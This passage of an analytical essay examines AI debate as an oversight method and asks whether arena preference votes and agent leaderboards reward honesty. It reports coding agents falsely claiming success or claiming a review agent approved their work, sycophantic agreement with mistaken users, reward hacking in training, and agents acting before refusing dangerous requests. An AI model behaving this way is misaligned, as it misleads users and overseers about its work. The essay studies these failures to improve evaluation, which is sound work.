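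Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other games for supervising AI. Debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap between supervisor and supervised system, but success in all four games declined as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Judges who start out wrong

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the participants in each condition to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Participants in the debate group each saw only one debate, between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy went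 from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is encouraging, but part of it could come from people losing confidence in their first answer. If everyone in the debate group had simply guessed, accuracy would have risen from 41% to 50%. In the end, 53 of 92 people answered correctly, and guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about one time in six. The final accuracy is also well below the 88% that human judges reached in Khan and colleagues' experiment, even though Claude Opus 4.5 is a far more capable model than GPT-4-Turbo. This shows that a capable debater doesn't guarantee an accurate judge, but it doesn't show that stronger debaters mislead people, because the topics were different and the debaters had no tool for verifying quotations.

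Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the small Gemma-3-4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also wrote either an accurate or a false belief about each topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions. After the debates, the model was right 93% of the time with the accurate belief and 8% with the false one. Its overall accuracy, about 51%, therefore mostly reflects how often the researchers gave it each belief.

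### Sides, order and questions in the model

A rating model for debates can include these influences as covariates, much as an arena adjusts for screen position:

log-odds that i beats j on question q = u_i − u_j + (a + h_q)T + δS + πL

The terms u_i and u_j are the debaters' skills, and a is the average truth advantage. The question effect h_q measures how much easier the correct answer to question q is to defend than usual. T is 1 if i has the correct answer and −1 if j has it. S is 1 if i speaks last, −1 if j does and 0 if they speak simultaneously. L is 1 if the judge leaned towards i's answer before the debate and −1 if it leaned towards j's. The coefficients δ and π give the sizes of the effects of speaking order and the judge's initial leaning. If the truth advantage differs between debaters, the analyst can replace a with the average of i's and j's truth advantages, which is equivalent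 to giving each debater separate correct and incorrect ratings, as Khan and colleagues do.

**Sides.** If A and B are equally skilled, but A argues for the correct answer in 70% of their debates, a truth advantage of 0.8 gives A 57.6% of the wins and a false lead of 53 Elo points. Having the debaters swap sides on every question removes this lead. Letting them choose their sides can bring it back, since a debater that knows more will pick the correct answer more often. Its rating then reflects both its knowledge and its persuasive skill.

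In Carro and colleagues' 2025 study, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates in five of six pairings when the models took turns. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between taking turns and speaking simultaneously. The two findings are compatible. If speaking last adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning, the last speaker wins 60% of debates between equals. If being honest adds 0.8, the judge is right 77% of the time when the honest debater speaks last and 60% when it speaks first. Averaged over the two orders, the judge is right 68.4% of the time, almost the same as the 69.0% without any order effect.

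Some of the second speaker's advantage in the 2025 study may have come from the choice of sides. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own beliefs, and it often picked the side this judge would like. But the actual judge had no such views. The second speaker was therefore often left with the answer that the first speaker believed, and that the actual judge perhaps believed too. Assigning sides at random would separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of the side argued.

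Researchers can fill in L only if they ask for the judge's answer before the debate. They can also balance the judges' starting beliefs, as Carro and colleagues did in 2026, so that neither debater benefits from them overall. The balance has to hold for each pair of debaters. Otherwise, one debater may face more sympathetic judges than its rival and get a higher rating as a result.

**Question difficulty.** Average accuracy can hide questions on which debate misleads the judge. If the truth advantage is 2 on half the questions and −0.4 on the other half, accuracy is 88% on the first half and 40% on the second. Overall accuracy is then 64%, even though the judge would do better on the second half by flipping a coin. When the correct answer nearly always wins, differences in skill also look too small, as they do under a strong position bias, unless the statistical model includes the truth advantage.

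Using the same questions in every match makes the comparison between debaters fairer, because no debater gets an easier set. But verdicts on the same question are correlated, and Khan and colleagues' main human test had 953 judgements on only 47 questions. If accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 47 questions leave a margin of error of at least six points. Testing accuracy on questions from outside the tournament, as Khan and colleagues did with AI judges, guards against debaters whose tactics suit a particular set.

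### Why judge accuracy needs known answers

Every term in the model except the truth advantage and the question effects can be estimated without knowing which answers are correct. T requires an answer key. If someone reversed the key, the estimated truth advantage would change from 0.8 to −0.8, and the model would fit the verdicts equally well. More debates wouldn't reveal the switch, and neither would agreement among judges, who may all fall for the same argument.

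Researchers therefore test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge doesn't, whereas people most need help with questions that nobody can yet answer. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. That was sensible for an experiment, but the truth is probably easier to defend on such questions than in a real scientific dispute.

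The lack of an answer key also matters during training. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model that got worse as its reward rose, which they could detect only because mathematics problems have checkable answers. A developer training a model to write research summaries would see the reward rise but have no direct sign that the summaries were getting worse. Mixing in some questions with known answers would help, provided the model can't distinguish them from the rest and they are about as hard for the judge to check.

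## Whether preference votes reward honesty

An answer key shows whether a debate judge picked the true answer, but not whether the debaters believed what they argued. An answer is accurate if it is true, while a model is honest if it doesn't mislead people about what it believes or has done. A model that gives an outdated drug dose it believes is correct is honest but inaccurate. A coding agent that falsely says it ran the tests is dishonest, even if the code works.

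Tests of truthfulness often measure capability as well. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes that scores on benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, correlate strongly with general capability. Its own 904 scenarios include honesty as a separate category of behaviour.

Votes can reward accuracy or honesty only if voters notice when it is missing. Suppose two agents both fail to finish a task. One admits it, and the other claims success. If the voter catches the false claim, the honest agent wins 90% of the time. If not, the other agent seems to have done better, and the honest one wins only 30%. When voters catch a share d of false claims,

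honest agent's win rate = 0.9d + 0.3(1 − d)

| False claims that voters catch | Honest agent's win rate | Honest agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −147 points |
| 10% | 36% | −100 points |
| A third | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 66% | 115 points |

If voters catch fewer than a third of the false claims, the ranking rewards lying.

### Confidence, agreement and citations

As earlier sections described, confident replies did well on Reddit and positive answers did well on Arena. Neither result shows that voters prefer falsehoods, because a model may sound more confident when it is right.

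Voters find agreement harder to discount, because people with a mistaken belief see nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it. Suppose users are wrong on 30% of questions, and on those they prefer an answer that agrees with them 70% of the time. A model that always agrees with users is then wrong on 30% of questions too, but it wins 56% of its comparisons with a model that always tells the truth, a lead of 42 Elo points.

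AI agents seem to give way easily. Arena found that when agents push back against users, they usually sound firm but rarely hold their ground. Some of those users were presumably right, so giving way was not always a mistake.

The most direct evidence on what voters fail to check is about citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used an AI system to split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page cited for it. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley–Terry model as covariates.

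Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer with one standard deviation more irrelevant citations beats an otherwise equal rival about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that users don't distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones. With about 800 votes, each coefficient has a standard error of at least 0.07, so the true coefficient for supporting citations could be 0.2 higher than the one for irrelevant citations. The analysis is also correlational, as they acknowledge. Longer answers contain more claims and so have room for more citations of every kind, and voters in this arena favored longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334 for length. Adding irrelevant citations at random to otherwise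 identical answers would show how much the citations themselves sway voters.

### Whether experts close the gap

Zhao and colleagues did a similar analysis for SciArena, where the initial votes came from 102 researchers. Each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour's training in the task. Their votes followed a different pattern:

| Feature | Coefficient in Search Arena | Coefficient in SciArena |
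|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (including contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Answer length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers tended to reject answers whose citations didn't support the claims. Their expertise is a plausible reason, but the two sites differ in other ways. SciArena gives both models the same 30 passages from scientific papers and removes most of the formatting. Its visitors also ask about the literature, so they have more reason to look at the citations. Having researchers and ordinary visitors vote on the same answers would isolate the effect of expertise.

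SciArena's experts are fairly reliable. On 400 examples, a second expert from a similar field agreed with the first 82% of the time, and experts who voted again after at least two weeks matched their own earlier votes 94% of the time. In Search Arena, experts agreed with the original voters on 68% of 100 sampled votes, excluding ties.

But expertise doesn't extend far beyond a person's own field. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community. They couldn't judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

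The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. Wu and colleagues report that the 357 clinicians on MedArena spent a median of 55 seconds on each pair of answers, which is enough time to recognise a wrong diagnosis but hardly enough to look up several references. Some still caught fabrications. One clinician noticed that a model had described a structure that wasn't in an image of brain tissue, and another noticed that a cited reference didn't seem to exist.

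Bold text had a coefficient of 0.631, so an answer with one standard deviation more of it would beat an equally good rival about 65% of the time. The margin of error is wide (57% to 73%), but formatting evidently influenced clinicians' votes. The 95% interval for the presence of citations, −0.10 to 0.32, is too wide to tell whether clinicians ignore citations or like them as much as Search Arena's voters do. Wu and colleagues warn that votes could favour incorrect but persuasive answers.

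Even a voter who catches every error can't tell whether an error was a mistake or deliberate. Expert votes can therefore make a ranking better reflect the models' accuracy without measuring their honesty.

### Where votes do track correctness

People can often check an answer by running the code or trying the recipe, and sometimes they already know roughly what the answer should be. In these cases, votes should carry information about accuracy.

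Miroyan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary chat arena. They hid the citations, so voters could judge only the text. Overall, the version with search won 143 votes and the other won 156, with 245 ties. On factual lookups, voters preferred the version with search (p = 0.012). The researchers attribute this preference to that version's more precise figures, dates and names.

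This result is weaker than it looks. The p-values seem to be one-sided, because a split of 156 to 143 gives the reported 0.244 only in a one-sided test. The two-sided p-value for factual lookups would be about 0.024. With eight kinds of prompt, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about 18% of the time. The preference for search on factual lookups was much stronger in Search Arena (p = 0.00006), but voters there could see the citations, which may have swayed them.

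Answer length also affected votes on factual lookups less than half as much as usual, with a coefficient of 0.156 instead of 0.334. Voters may rely less on appearance when a question has a definite answer, or they may want short answers to short questions. Factual lookups made up only 19.3% of Search Arena's prompts.

A correlation between arena ratings and accuracy benchmarks would not show whether voters reward honesty. More capable models tend to do better on both, so the two could correlate strongly even if no voter ever checked a fact. The two also don't always improve together. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on Arena data, it got better at Arena-style prompts but not at general knowledge. A more informative test would show voters pairs in which exactly one answer is correct and count how often they pick it.

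### Agent Arena's random assignment

Arena's Agent leaderboard ranks agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, without asking anyone to compare two answers. Arena assigns each session a main model at random and records what happens. The first version of this leaderboard averaged five signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
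| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" | User |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaints | User |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts the agent's fix after correcting it | User |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needs to recover from a command-line error | Session log |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist | Session log |

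For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, as in a trial of persuasion:

effect of model A = average outcome with A − average outcome across all models, equally weighted

Suppose A, B and C succeed in 70%, 60% and 50% of sessions. The baseline is 60%, so A's effect is +10 percentage points. If the site gives A half the sessions and B and C a quarter each, the raw success rate is 62.5%. Arena corrects for this by reweighting the sessions, much as a leaderboard can reweight groups of voters. Each of A's sessions counts as two thirds of a session and each session from B or C counts as four thirds, which brings the overall rate back to 60%.

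In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with a net improvement of 12.19% over the baseline, which was the average of the 49 models then on the list (Arena, 2026). This figure would fall if stronger models joined the list, even if Claude Opus 5 performed as before.

Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks on average. It also makes the Bradley–Terry formula unnecessary, because each model has its own average outcome and ranking models by their averages can't produce a cycle.

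### What random assignment leaves in place

Random assignment shows which model causes more approval, whether or not the approval is deserved. Suppose two agents each finish 70% of their tasks. A reports its failures, while B always claims success. Users approve 90% of the work they believe is finished and 10% of the work they know is unfinished, and they catch 40% of B's false claims. A's approval rate is then 66% and B's is 80%. A randomised trial would correctly measure this 14-percentage-point gap, but the gap comes entirely from B's false claims.

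Random assignment also doesn't prevent bias in a signal that counts only some of what happens afterwards. The original Steerability score counted only what happened after a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time earned no credit. On 30 September 2026, Arena extended the score to every turn it can judge. Bash recovery had the same flaw because it ignored sessions without errors, and on 12 October Arena replaced it with a count of failures per command. Confirmed success could be biased in a similar way if users are more likely to click after some models' work than after others'.

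Steerability may also reward agreement. A user who wrongly corrects an agent will probably be satisfied if the agent gives in, but may complain again if it politely stands by the right answer.

An AI judge now decides which command-line failures were the agent's fault. This is probably an improvement, because the old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors inside longer commands. But if the judge is more lenient towards one model's way of working, that model benefits in every session, and assigning models at random doesn't cancel the bias.

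Arena announced another update to the signals and their definitions on 18 November, along with a new Agent Arena Index. Four days later, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) listed four signals: Task Completion, Praise vs Complaint, Steerability and Bash Reliability. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index by 107 points because of signals other than Task Completion, on which it came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 1,338 points to 1,346. Someone who cares mainly about finished work might reasonably choose Sonnet, which also cost about a quarter as much per task.

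### The Alignment Index

None of those four signals measures honesty directly. Arena's separate Alignment Index comes closer because it covers false attribution and deceptive completion as well as unauthorised actions.

Deceptive completion closely resembles what Arena had earlier called "bluffing", in which an agent presents a partly finished job as complete. False attribution presumably means crediting a statement or decision to someone who didn't make it. Both are failures of honesty, but an unauthorised action is a different kind of failure, because an agent can exceed its permissions and openly say so.

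The index has an advantage over votes because a session log records what the agent did. If an agent reports that all the tests passed, a judge can look for the test run in the log, while a user who reads only the final message can't. But the log doesn't record what the model believed, so the index works better for judging honesty about actions than about beliefs.

When a model acts and then refuses, someone who reads only its final message can think that nothing happened. For its agent safety leaderboard of 3 December, Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests, such as help with fraud, in a sandbox without internet access. AI models graded the results. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had taken some action.

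Serious dishonesty seems fairly rare, which makes it hard to measure. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

At such low rates, a judge's false alarms can determine the ranking. Suppose two agents each misrepresent their work in 2% of sessions, and the judge catches 80% of these cases. It also wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions from the first agent, which writes detailed reports, and 3% from the second, whose reports are terse. The judge then flags 2.6% of the first agent's sessions and 4.5% of the second's. The second agent looks much less honest, although about two thirds of its flags are false alarms.

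People could estimate these error rates by checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged sessions for each model. Developers could also plant tasks that an agent can't complete, such as one with a missing file, and count how often the agent reports that it can't complete them. As with known-answer questions in debate training, this works only if the agent can't tell planted tasks from real ones.
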